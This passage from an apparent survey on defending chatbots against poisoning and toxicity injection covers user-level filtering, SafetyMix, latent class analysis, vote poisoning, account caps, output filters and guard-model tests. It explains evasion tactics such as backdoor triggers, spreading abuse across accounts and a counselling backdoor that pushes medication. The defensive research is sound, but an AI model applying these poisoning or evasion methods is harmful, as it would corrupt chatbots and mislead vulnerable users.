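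Such tasks can't show the main drawback of having a model rewrite every message a chatbot learns from. Developers train on real conversations because people write in ways that crowdworkers and language models don't. A chatbot trained on rewritten messages learns the rewriter's style instead, and slang, jokes and dialect may disappear along with the abuse. Optimus changes only the flagged replies, so it preserves much more of what honest users wrote.

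Rewriting should work best when the trigger is an odd string that a paraphrase would drop. It may work less well when the trigger is an ordinary phrase or a topic, since a faithful rewrite would keep the meaning. The test used five existing attacks, none of which were designed to survive rewriting. The rewriting model also has to read whatever the attacker wrote, so hidden instructions might corrupt its output, as they corrupted some of Optimus's replacement replies. Halloran and Bhatt used a rewriting model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, presumably so that it would process harmful text, but such a model could be easier to manipulate into writing something toxic.

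## Judging users instead of single messages

A toxicity classifier that is often wrong about single messages can still be right about the person who sent them. Suppose it flags 60% of a hostile user's messages and 10% of an ordinary user's, and that its errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If the developer judges each user on one message, 40% of hostile users get through and 10% of ordinary users lose their data. Now suppose the developer waits until each user has sent 20 messages and discards everything from anyone with at least seven flags. If $q$ is the chance that a message gets a flag, the chance of discarding a user is:

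$$P(X\ge 7)=\sum_{k=7}^{20}\binom{20}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{20-k}$$

The rule catches about 99.4% of hostile users ($q=0.6$) and wrongly catches about 0.2% of ordinary ones ($q=0.1$). It also removes abusive messages that the classifier failed to flag, which no message-level filter can do.

The advantage disappears if the attacker opens 20 new accounts and sends one message from each. The developer must again judge each account by a single message, and on average eight of the 20 abusive messages get through.

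Even with a single account, an attacker can avoid detection by mixing toxic messages with harmless ones. In Weeks and colleagues' backdoor attack, only two of the five user messages in a poisoned thread were toxic. An account that ran four such threads would send eight toxic messages and 12 harmless ones, and at the same flag rates it would escape the seven-flag rule 62% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to five flags reduces this to 19%, but the rule then wrongly catches 4.3% of ordinary users.

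The classifier's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a program rewords every insult in the same way, a classifier that misses one will probably miss the next. If rewording cut the flag rate from 60% to 30%, the seven-flag rule would miss 61% of attackers who send only abuse.

### SafetyMix

The main test of user-level defences is SafetyMix, a benchmark from Meta introduced in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. The developer trains a small toxicity classifier on these labels without knowing which users are honest. SafetyMix therefore measures how well the classifier performs when some labels are false, not how toxic a chatbot becomes.

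The messages are real ones that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier safety dataset. Each training set has only 200 of them, at about ten per user, and half of the users are hostile. Ju and colleagues compared several ways to clean the labels:

- *Per-example removal* trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It drops every example where the prediction and the user's label disagree.
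- *Per-user removal* makes the same predictions but drops all of a user's data if too many of their labels disagree.
- *Combined removal* drops the worst users completely, then drops the remaining users' suspicious examples.
- *Soft PURR* gives each example a score that mixes its own trustworthiness with the average for the same user's other examples, and drops those with low scores.

The table shows the finished classifier's error rate in per cent. Guessing would give about 50%. "Perfect removal" uses the benchmark's record of which examples to drop.

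| What the hostile users do | No defence | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users honest) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| The same, on hard examples | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Call everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Call everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
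| Label carelessly | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Send only disguised abuse, labelled safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

Knowing who wrote each example clearly helps in most rows, but only when combined with a check on the examples themselves. Per-user removal alone did no better than per-example removal. Ju and colleagues think per-user removal is too severe because most of the hostile users also supply some correct labels. The tiny training sets probably exaggerate this drawback, since a large service could discard all of a suspect user's data and still have enough to train on.

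The last row of the table most closely resembles a toxicity injection attack. In dialogue-based learning, users don't label their own messages, but training on a message treats it as a good reply, so an abusive message is in effect labelled safe. Every method in the table made the classifier worse in this case. Another method, which blends each user's label with the model's own prediction, performed only as well as no defence.

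It isn't clear why the methods failed so badly here. Per-user removal discarded 63% of the hostile examples and no honest ones, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. But the data also lacked such examples after perfect removal, which lowered the error rate to 5%.

A chatbot developer would care more about the 63%, because that is the share of the poison removed. That is still too low, since even a filter that catches 70% of abusive messages lets too many through.

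Ju and colleagues also tried soft PURR on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers marked which messages were bad responses, and an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. Judging each message together with the user's other messages identified bad responses more accurately than scoring each message alone. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and "bad" included messages that were merely off topic. Nobody trained a chatbot on the filtered conversations to see whether it became less toxic.

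### What BlenderBot 3's users did

User-level defences depend on hostile users offending repeatedly, and the BlenderBot 3 deployment gave evidence that they do. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be bad and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all user messages. Shuster and colleagues found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, and they planned to filter later training data by user.

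A year later, in the follow-up paper *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations and used them to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this definition. Crowdworkers judged 23.0% of the human messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. So even the ordinary conversations contained some abuse, unlike those of the simulated honest users in Weeks and colleagues' experiments.

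Xu and colleagues released one version of their data that leaves out every conversation in which the person triggered the safety classifier. A rule this strict needs a classifier with very few false alarms. At the 10% false-alarm rate in the example above, 88% of ordinary users would get at least one flag in 20 messages.

Xu and colleagues also applied per-user removal to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They trained a reward model, which predicts whether people would judge a reply good or bad, on about 94,000 votes. Removing users whose votes disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%. This comparison favours the second model because crowdworkers also labelled the test set, but the gain from filtering users was still modest.

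Training the chatbot on its own replies instead of users' messages made a bigger difference. When Xu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter BlenderBot on everything users had said, the share of its replies that the reward model rated good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. The share rose to 90.4% when they trained it on the chatbot's past replies, encouraging those the reward model rated good and discouraging the rest. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the same reward model chose the training examples and graded the result. But human judges also preferred BlenderBot 3x, which used this approach, to its predecessor.

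To poison a chatbot trained this way, an attacker would have to provoke it into abusive replies and get the reward model to score them highly. The reward model learns partly from users' votes, so the attacker could target those votes.

### When hostile raters are the majority

Ju and colleagues' methods compare each user with a model trained on all users' data. If hostile users supply most of that data and agree with each other, the honest users look suspicious. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposes a method that can work even then. Several users rate each message as safe or unsafe, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis infers the true labels from the pattern of ratings.

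The technique assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, $A$ and $B$, and that each user has a fixed probability of answering "safe" for each group. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of messages in the two groups, and $r_j$ is user $j$'s rating, the probability that a message belongs to $A$ is:

$$P(A\mid r_1,\ldots,r_m)=\frac{\pi_A\prod_j P_j(r_j\mid A)}{\pi_A\prod_j P_j(r_j\mid A)+\pi_B\prod_j P_j(r_j\mid B)}$$

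At first the developer knows neither the groups nor the users' habits. The algorithm starts with a guess. It uses the habits to sort the messages, then uses the sorted messages to re-estimate the habits, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. It never reads the messages, so it needs no language model and very little computing power.

Latent class analysis can get useful information from users who consistently lie. Suppose four hostile users, who lie 95% of the time, rate a message safe and one honest user rates it unsafe. A majority vote would label the message safe. Once the method has estimated how these users rate messages, it counts the four "safe" ratings as strong evidence that the message is unsafe.

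The ratings alone can't show which group is safe. If we swap the names of the two groups and treat honest users as liars and vice versa, the model fits the data just as well. Ilagan therefore assumes that the larger group is safe. This is reasonable for a decent chatbot's own replies, although Ilagan notes that it could fail in a small batch. It is riskier for messages written by users, because an attacker with enough accounts could make most of them abusive.

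Ilagan tested the method on 200 messages, each rated by five of 50 simulated users. The method inferred the labels very accurately when 90% of the users were hostile and reversed 95% of their ratings. When those users instead gave random ratings 95% of the time, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Hostile users can therefore defeat the method by rating at random, because random ratings contain no pattern it can use.

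Random answers would sabotage the labels, but they give the attacker little control over what the chatbot learns. An attacker who wants a backdoor might rate honestly except on messages that contain the trigger. Someone who lies about one message in 20 has the same 5% error rate as the honest users in Ilagan's simulation. Latent class analysis ignores the text, so it can't detect that all the lies are about messages with the same phrase. Nobody seems to have tested this attack.

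The method also requires a lot of work from users. In Ilagan's experiments, each person rated 20 messages on average, which Ilagan estimates is five times as many as Ju and colleagues' approach would need. Some of those messages would come from other people's private conversations. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the two approaches directly, so we don't know which works better when hostile users are a minority.

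*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data, in which people choose between two replies. It estimates each rater's reliability and the true preferences together, then gives more weight in training to the judgements that seem more reliable. This avoids banning anyone, but it still assumes one true preference behind each disagreement.

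Inconsistent raters may be honest, and removing them can change the verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts about whether content was harmful, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. Honest people's rating habits may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how one person's ratings might shift with working conditions, which would blur the patterns that latent class analysis relies on.

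### Poisoning through votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and IBM, showed that one ordinary user can change a model for everybody by writing prompts and voting on the replies. Votes can do this even though they seem much weaker than messages, since a user can only vote on replies that the model has given.

The experiments used Zephyr, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, and trained it on votes with KTO, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. In the first experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples and tried to teach the model that an invented animal exists. Before training, the model preferred the attacker's claims to sensible alternatives on 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it preferred them on 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack, and on 97% when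 the attacker was two-sided.

The attack also worked with false financial news and insecure code. With 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred code with a security flaw 53% of the time, up from at most 3%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

Adding honest votes didn't help much. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model preferred the false news 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with 32% without poison. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the ordinary examples came from a dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, and they were unrelated to the false claims. Votes from people who had asked about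 the same companies might have counteracted the attack better.

The headline figures also overstate what a user would see. They measure which of two statements the model assigns a higher probability, and a model may rate a false statement as more probable without including it in an answer. Hilel and colleagues found a much weaker effect on open-ended answers about the invented facts, and also when they trained with DPO instead of KTO. They didn't try to make the model abusive. That may be harder, since the attacker would first have to get a polite assistant to produce an abusive reply to vote for.

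Hilel and colleagues suggest auditing and cleaning the feedback, and being cautious about training on unfiltered votes. They tested none of these defences and acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that would stop the attack.

The BlenderBot 3 data suggests that a rule of ignoring votes from anyone who abuses the chatbot would discard many honest votes. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated as good 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those with no vote. Likes were less reliable there than in ordinary conversations, but still somewhat informative. The rule would also miss an attacker like the one Hilel and colleagues describe, who doesn't need to be rude.

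Another option is to discard feedback that a language model disagrees with, but this might remove useful corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with or without simulated written feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors that a small model fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%, and a large model's from 86.3% to 95.6%. In the cases where the large model succeeded only with feedback, a judge model preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. Feedback is most valuable when it contains information the model lacks, which is also when the model is least able to check it.

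### Account limits, caps and duplicates

None of these defences has been tested against the attack that Weeks and colleagues studied. The training data in that study consisted of separate threads with no accounts attached, so there were no users to judge. Testing a defence would mean assigning the poisoned threads to accounts, and the result would depend heavily on how many accounts the attacker had.

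Capping how much training data each account can contribute would force an attacker to use more accounts, but it is a better defence against indiscriminate injection than against backdoors. With a cap of five pairs per account, poisoning 1% of a million pairs takes 2,000 accounts. By Souly and colleagues' curve, about 34 examples can plant a backdoor, and seven accounts could supply them. Even if a one-sided attacker needed ten times as many examples, 68 accounts would be enough. Similarly, 250 poisoned votes were already effective in Hilel and colleagues' experiments, and 50 accounts could cast them under a cap of five votes each.

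The developer can combine a cap with user-level judgement by using an account's full history to decide whether to trust it, then training on only a few of its messages. The developer could also leave out accounts with fewer than 20 messages, which stops an attacker from using each account once. The attacker's best response is to send 19 harmless messages and one abusive one from each account. At the flag rates above, such an account would almost always pass the seven-flag rule. The attacker would have to send 20 times as many messages, but that is a small obstacle when software agents write them.

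Requiring a phone number or a payment for each account would probably make attacks more expensive, but it would also drive away some honest users. No one has measured its effect on poisoning.

Duplicate detection can compare messages across accounts. An attacker who splits the work between 100 accounts still has to repeat the trigger, and repetitive toxic replies made the backdoor far more effective on BlenderBot. A developer could look for unusual phrases that recur in the contexts of toxic replies from unrelated accounts. This should work best for a rare trigger, because an ordinary phrase would also appear in many honest conversations. The classifier would also have to recognise enough of the replies as toxic for the connection to be detectable. Like the caps, this proposal is untested.

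The closest measurements come from federated learning, where each contributor trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends the developer the changes to its weights. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested ways of deciding how far to trust each of seven contributors, two of them malicious. Its own method reduced the influence of both attackers to about zero and kept all five honest contributors. An older method, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to contributors whose updates look too similar, also suppressed both attackers but excluded an honest contributor for most of training.

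Reputation scores can also leave malicious users trusted. In simulations for *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), one scheme let malicious contributors keep reputations as high as about 0.85 when contributors' data differed, while a stronger scheme pushed them close to zero. Chatbot users differ a great deal, so a developer should expect this harder case. These systems also score the same contributors over many rounds of training, whereas an attacker on a public chatbot can abandon an account as soon as it loses trust and open another.

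## Checking replies before they are sent

Some injected toxicity is likely to get past all these defences and into the finished chatbot. The developer can catch it with an output filter, which checks each reply before the user sees it. The chatbot writes one or more candidate replies, and a toxicity classifier or guard model scores each one in the context of the conversation. The software then sends a reply that passed. If none passed, it generates new ones, sends a canned sentence or refuses to answer.

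An output filter works the same way whatever made the chatbot toxic. It can block abuse that an attacker injected, that was left over from the original training, or that a user has just provoked. Blocked replies also stay out of the conversation, so they can't provoke honest users into abusive answers that later become training data.

How the software handles flagged replies can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. Suppose somebody uses a trigger, and 18 of the chatbot's 20 candidate replies are abusive. A filter that catches 80% of abusive replies and never flags harmless ones leaves three or four abusive candidates and two harmless ones. If the software picks one of these at random, the user gets abuse about 64% of the time. If the chatbot instead writes a single reply and the software refuses whenever the filter flags it, the user gets abuse only 18% of the time. Choosing among several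 candidates gives a very toxic chatbot more chances to produce abuse that the filter misses. When only two of the 20 candidates are abusive, both policies let abuse through about 2% of the time, and choosing among candidates is better because it avoids refusals.

### The two-stage filter

Weeks and colleagues tested a filter that uses their toxicity classifier twice. It first removes toxic pairs from the training data. After deployment, the chatbot writes 20 candidates for each reply, and the filter discards the ones it flags. If it flags all 20, the software sends the one with the lowest toxicity score. The table compares the RTRs, in per cent, with those from filtering only the training data, when the attacker poisons 30% of threads.

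| Chatbot and test inputs | Training data only, non-adaptive attacker | Two-stage, non-adaptive attacker | Training data only, adaptive attacker | Two-stage, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, clean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 1.70 |
| DD-BART, toxic | 5.86 | 5.42 | 36.72 | 18.24 |
| DD-BART, triggered (varied abuse) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 46.56 | 13.38 |
| BlenderBot, clean | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
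| BlenderBot, toxic | 2.22 | 1.02 | 15.84 | 13.68 |
| BlenderBot, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.78 | 0.16 |

The second check adds little when the attacker doesn't adapt, because the first has already removed nearly all the poison. Against the adaptive attacker, it halves DD-BART's toxicity on toxic inputs and cuts it by more than two-thirds on triggered ones. Of the defences in the original tests, this one worked best overall.

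The output check probably helps because a chatbot trained on disguised abuse doesn't always reproduce the disguise, so the check can recognise abuse that the training filter missed. The attacker's program swapped words for near-synonyms separately in each message, which left the chatbot no consistent pattern to copy. The chatbot learned to produce abuse in its own wording, and its earlier training favours common words over odd synonyms. Weeks and colleagues asked whether the replies would be disguised well enough to evade the filter, but they didn't analyse the wording of the replies. This explanation is therefore an inference from the RTRs: the second check should have made little difference if the chatbot had copied the disguise perfectly.

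BlenderBot benefited much less on toxic inputs. Its RTR under the adaptive attack fell only from 15.84% to 13.68%, and using Perspective only on the training data did slightly better, at 13.14%.

The rule of sending the least toxic candidate may also have made the filter look worse than necessary. In the non-adaptive test, the same classifier checked the replies and measured the RTR. If it used the same threshold for both, every reply that passed the filter counted as clean, so the remaining 5.42% must be cases where the classifier flagged all 20 candidates and the software sent one anyway. Sending a canned refusal in those cases would have reduced the measured rate to zero, though not the true rate, but the chatbot would have refused to answer roughly one in 20 toxic messages.

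### Harmless questions that draw toxic replies

Checking users' messages can't replace checking replies, because a harmless-looking message can draw a toxic reply. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) studied this in chatbots that nobody had deliberately poisoned. They sent posts from a 4chan politics board to a small version of BlenderBot and scored the posts and replies with Perspective. About 8% of the replies were toxic, and most of those answered posts that Perspective rated as non-toxic. Toxic posts were still more likely to draw a toxic reply, with about 11% doing so compared with 7% of the others.

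Si and colleagues then built ToxicBuddy, a language model that writes harmless-looking queries similar to the ones that had drawn toxic replies. They tested it on three chatbots that it had not been developed against. When queried by the strongest versions of ToxicBuddy, a large BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 10.57% of queries, and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit, did so for 10.70%. Safe messages used for comparison drew toxic replies less than 1% of the time.

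They tested three defences. The table shows how often, in per cent, the large BlenderBot gave toxic replies to the basic version of ToxicBuddy and to two strengthened versions.

| Version of ToxicBuddy | No defence | Distillation | Safety filter | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.67 | 3.27 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| Strengthened, first method | 10.57 | 4.03 | 1.07 | 3.97 |
| Strengthened, second method | 9.90 | 3.97 | 1.23 | 5.73 |

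Distillation replaces the chatbot with a smaller model trained to imitate it. The smaller model was less than half as toxic, and its perplexity was almost the same (27.3 compared with 28.0), so there was no sign of lost quality. SaFeRDialogues is a collection of 10,000 conversations for teaching a chatbot to respond gracefully when somebody objects to something it said. Fine-tuning on it removed 42% to 62% of the toxic replies. Si and colleagues describe the effect of this fine-tuning on quality as mild but give no measurement.

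The safety filter replaces any message it considers unsafe with a marker, and the developer decides what to show instead. It removed almost 90% of the large BlenderBot's toxic replies but only about two-thirds of DialoGPT's. Si and colleagues conclude that the filter greatly reduces the chatbot's usefulness, because people who ask harmless questions don't get a proper answer.

They also didn't measure how much users lose when the filter blocks a reply, and the loss may be smaller than they suggest. A user who misses a toxic reply hasn't lost much, and the software could ask the chatbot for another one. The important number is how many good replies the filter blocks by mistake, which they don't report.

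The toxicity rates are also rough. When three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they judged only 53% of the texts that Perspective had flagged to be toxic, and Perspective had caught 64% of the toxic ones. A second classifier flagged fewer than half as many of DialoGPT's replies to the basic queries as Perspective did. The safety filter's advantage over the other two defences is probably too large to be a measurement error, but ToxicBuddy was not designed to evade the filter.

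### When the harmful reply is good advice

An output filter has much less to detect when the attacker wants to influence users rather than abuse them. In the counselling study by Xia and colleagues, a two-sided attacker teaches the chatbot to steer distressed clients towards medication. The trigger is a phrase that a distressed person might naturally use, so real clients would activate the backdoor themselves.

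Xia and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. In the immediate attack, the chatbot recommends a named antidepressant in its next reply. In the three-step attack, it first comforts the client, then raises the idea of treatment, and only then names a drug. The open-ended attack lasts 15 replies and adapts to whatever the client says. It counts as successful whenever a reply steers the client towards professional assessment, therapy or medication, even without mentioning a drug, so the three success rates measure different things.

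With 500 poisoned dialogues, the immediate attack succeeded in 82% to 92% of triggered tests, depending on the model and dataset. The three-step attack succeeded in 57% to 66%, and the open-ended attack in 75% to 93% of replies. Scores for counselling quality stayed close to those of an unpoisoned model. With 100 poisoned dialogues, the immediate attack succeeded in at most 19% of tests.

The reported injection rate for the immediate attack is under 0.6% of individual exchanges, but the 500 poisoned dialogues made up about 10% of the dialogues in one training set and 17% in the other. The attack did about equally well on both sets, which fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

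Filtering the training data barely helped. Two filters that used lists of forbidden words caught none of the poisoned dialogues. Qwen3Guard, which checked each counsellor reply together with the conversation before it, rejected between 0.4% and 0.6% of them. It labels each reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and the test rejected a dialogue only if at least one reply was labelled unsafe. Rejecting dialogues with controversial replies too might have caught more, but it would probably have removed honest discussions of medication.

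The other defences act after the model has been trained on poisoned data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeed against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 500 poisoned dialogues.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard on replies | DPO | Safety reward model with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 84.33 | 56.72 | 85.07 | 50.75 |
| Three-step | 66.42 | 50.00 | 66.42 | 49.25 |
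| Open-ended | 87.06 | 85.71 | 83.03 | 76.99 |

Llama Guard blocked about a third of the successful immediate attacks but fewer than 2% of the steering replies in the open-ended attack. This makes sense, because a guard model can detect the risk in a single reply that names a prescription drug, whereas a suggestion to see a doctor looks fine by itself.

The test also put Llama Guard at a disadvantage. It received only the client's latest message and the chatbot's reply, so it couldn't detect steering that developed over several turns. The text was in Chinese, and the guard's general safety categories don't fit counselling well. A guard model that received the whole conversation and rules written for counsellors might do better.

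The last two columns show attempts to realign the poisoned model with 10,000 examples from a general safety dataset. One used DPO. The other trained a separate reward model to score safety, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make high-scoring replies more likely. DPO barely helped here, although it worked well in Optimus. This is probably because the training pairs in Optimus contrasted harmless replies with the actual poison, while general safety data contains few examples of a counsellor pushing medication. PPO did better, but about half of the immediate attacks still worked.

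### How often an unpoisoned counsellor gives the same advice

The open-ended results are hard to interpret without a control, since a good counsellor also suggests professional help to people in despair. Xia and colleagues therefore gave an unpoisoned model the same conversation histories and generated its next reply at each step. At the largest poisoning budget, the unpoisoned model gave the target advice in 43% to 67% of replies. In the setting used to test the defences, its rate was 59.65%, compared with 87.06% for the poisoned model.

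The backdoor's measurable effect in that setting is therefore about 27 percentage points, much less than the headline figure. It was eight points in one other combination of model and dataset, and 50 in another. But the control probably understates the effect, because the poisoned model had produced the conversation histories, and an unpoisoned model tends to stay on the subject of treatment once a conversation has turned to it. In the setting used for the defences, the poisoned model's lead averaged 56 points over the first three replies and five points over the last five.

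If the backdoor has most of its effect early in the conversation, an output filter should help most there too, because blocking the first few steering replies might keep the conversation from turning to treatment at all. The Llama Guard test couldn't measure this because it left the original conversation in place after each blocked reply. However, Llama Guard blocked so few replies in the open-ended attack that the effect would probably have been small.

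A filter has to determine whether a suggestion of treatment suits this client at this point, because blocking every such suggestion would withhold advice that many clients need. That is much harder than recognising an insult. Filtering is easier where there is a right answer. Xia and colleagues also poisoned a maths-tutoring chatbot with 60 dialogues, and it endorsed a student's wrong solution in nearly 99% of immediate attacks. An output filter that had the correct solution could presumably catch most of those replies.

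### Current guard models on companion chatbots

Guard models are poor at judging companion chatbots' replies even without an attack. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who pressured ten current chatbots playing friends or partners. They then tested whether other models could recognise the harmful replies. The test had 857 conversation excerpts, each ending with a reply to judge, and covered 13 kinds of harm, from verbal abuse to manipulation.

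Liao and colleagues report accuracy and F1. Those scores and the test's counts of 528 unsafe and 329 safe excerpts are enough to calculate each model's recall and its false alarm rate, the share of safe excerpts that it flags. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI's open guard model) | 36 | 22 |
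| Qwen3Guard | 47 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | 36 |
| CompanionGuard | 74 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 | 73 |

The three existing guard models missed more than half of the harmful replies. The general-purpose models (Gemini, Claude and GPT) caught far more but also flagged many safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything and still had the highest F1 score of all the models, so a high F1 score does not rule out many false alarms. CompanionGuard, which Liao and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on similar conversations, had the best balance in this test between catching harmful replies and allowing safe ones.

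The guard models used their built-in rules here, while the general-purpose models and CompanionGuard had a description of the 13 harms. Giving the guard models that description raised gpt-oss-safeguard's recall to 46%, but Qwen3Guard's fell to 30% and Llama Guard's to 16%. Even with the description, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard never correctly identified manipulation or control, the harms closest to the counselling attack. CompanionGuard identified control well (an F1 of 78%) but manipulation less well (46%).

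The false alarm rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Each safe excerpt comes from a conversation that went wrong at the chatbot's next reply, so a model that flagged one may have been reacting to real warning signs. Still, a developer would need much lower rates before blocking replies automatically. If 1% of a companion's replies were harmful, a filter with CompanionGuard's error rates would block about 270 harmless replies for every seven harmful ones.

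The labels are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them in a separate step, in which it was told which harmful behaviour to look for, and they agreed closely with human judgements in a check. Without that hint, which a filter on a live service wouldn't have either, the same model disagreed with the labels on 28% of the excerpts. CompanionGuard also had an advantage because the test resembled its training data. On a separate set of real companion conversations, its F1 fell from 77% to 59%, though that was still about twice Llama Guard's.

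Guard models can do much better on attempts to extract dangerous information over several turns, as Nemotron did in *Defensive M2S*. But Nemotron read about 3,000 tokens per conversation to get that result. The compressed version of a conversation is about 175 tokens and leaves out everything the chatbot said, so it might help identify hostile users but can't be used for an output filter, which has to read the reply.

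### How long the user waits

An output filter delays the conversation, and the delay depends on when it runs. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model that checks replies sentence by sentence, compares three arrangements. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the reply, $M$ the number of sentences, $v$ the chatbot's speed in tokens per second, and $D$ the time for one check. The total times are:

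$$T_{\text{after}}=\frac{N}{v}+D,\qquad T_{\text{pause}}=\frac{N}{v}+MD,\qquad T_{\text{parallel}}=\frac{N}{v}+(M-1)\Delta+D$$

In the first arrangement, the filter checks the finished reply once. In the second, the chatbot pauses after each sentence for a check. In the third, the chatbot writes the next sentence while the filter checks the previous one, so it waits only if the check takes longer than writing a sentence. The extra wait per sentence is $\Delta=\max(0,\,D-N/(Mv))$, where $D$ is the time for a check and $N/(Mv)$ is the time to write a sentence.

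The average reply in *SentGuard* had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, writing the reply takes 3.2 seconds. Checking it once at the end, or checking sentences in parallel with the writing, brings the total to about 3.24 seconds. Pausing to check each sentence brings it to about 3.78. With one check at the end, the user sees nothing until the whole reply is ready, while parallel checking can show the first sentence after about a quarter of a second.

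The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one kind of guard model that judges the finished reply and another that labels each token as the chatbot produces it, so that the software can stop partway through. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that another filter that works during generation raised the total time for a 1,024-token reply by about 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. With the first safety check included, the first token took 127 milliseconds instead of 104.

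Checking a reply after every token creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of tokens at random, it would interrupt 80% of harmless 160-token replies. As one remedy, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) adopts Qwen3Guard's rule of treating a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would interrupt under 2% of those harmless replies. The real improvement will be smaller because neighbouring verdicts depend on almost the same text, so a filter that is wrong about one token will often be wrong about the next.

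Guard models that write out their reasoning before each verdict are too slow for repeated checks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) proposes a guard that produces a probability of harm in one step, making it fast enough to run after every sentence. It argues that the guard can skip the reasoning because the evidence of harm is usually in the reply itself. That is true of insults, but not of a counselling chatbot that keeps bringing up medication or a companion chatbot that ignores signs of distress.

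If a reply is stopped partway, the chatbot also can't quietly replace it, because the user has already seen the beginning. A chatbot that makes small talk can usually avoid this by having the whole reply checked before it is shown. At 50 tokens per second, it can finish a 20-token reply in 0.4 seconds, which leaves time to check the reply and try again. Writing 20 candidates, as in the two-stage filter, takes much more computing power, but the chatbot can write them in parallel. Showing a reply before the filter has finished makes more sense for assistants that write long answers.

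## Cleaning toxic and forged text from the conversation history

An output filter can block a toxic reply, but the messages that provoked it stay in the conversation and can provoke another. Context sanitisation means removing, rewriting or relabelling parts of the conversation before the model reads it. This matters even for a chatbot that never retrains, because every reply depends on the history and a hostile user writes about half of it.

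Developers can edit the conversation history because the model does not store it. As Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, and the model continues that text. The software can send an edited version while the user still sees the original.

### Harmless messages that add up

In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that turn toxic over a conversation even when no single message would make them toxic. They trained an attacking chatbot on comments arranged from mild to toxic and had it hold five-exchange conversations with other chatbots. In 500 conversations with a version of DialoGPT, they found 205 opening sentences that led to a toxic reply at some point. When they sent each of these sentences to DialoGPT alone,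 as existing safety tests did, only 37 drew a toxic reply, so those tests would have judged the other 82% safe.

The opening sentences weren't solely responsible, since the attacking chatbot wrote four more messages in each conversation. They did make a difference, though. Conversations that began with one of them turned toxic 36% of the time, compared with 10% for openings from a standard set of provocative prompts. (This comparison flatters the 205 sentences a little, because DialoGPT was also the chatbot used to find them.)

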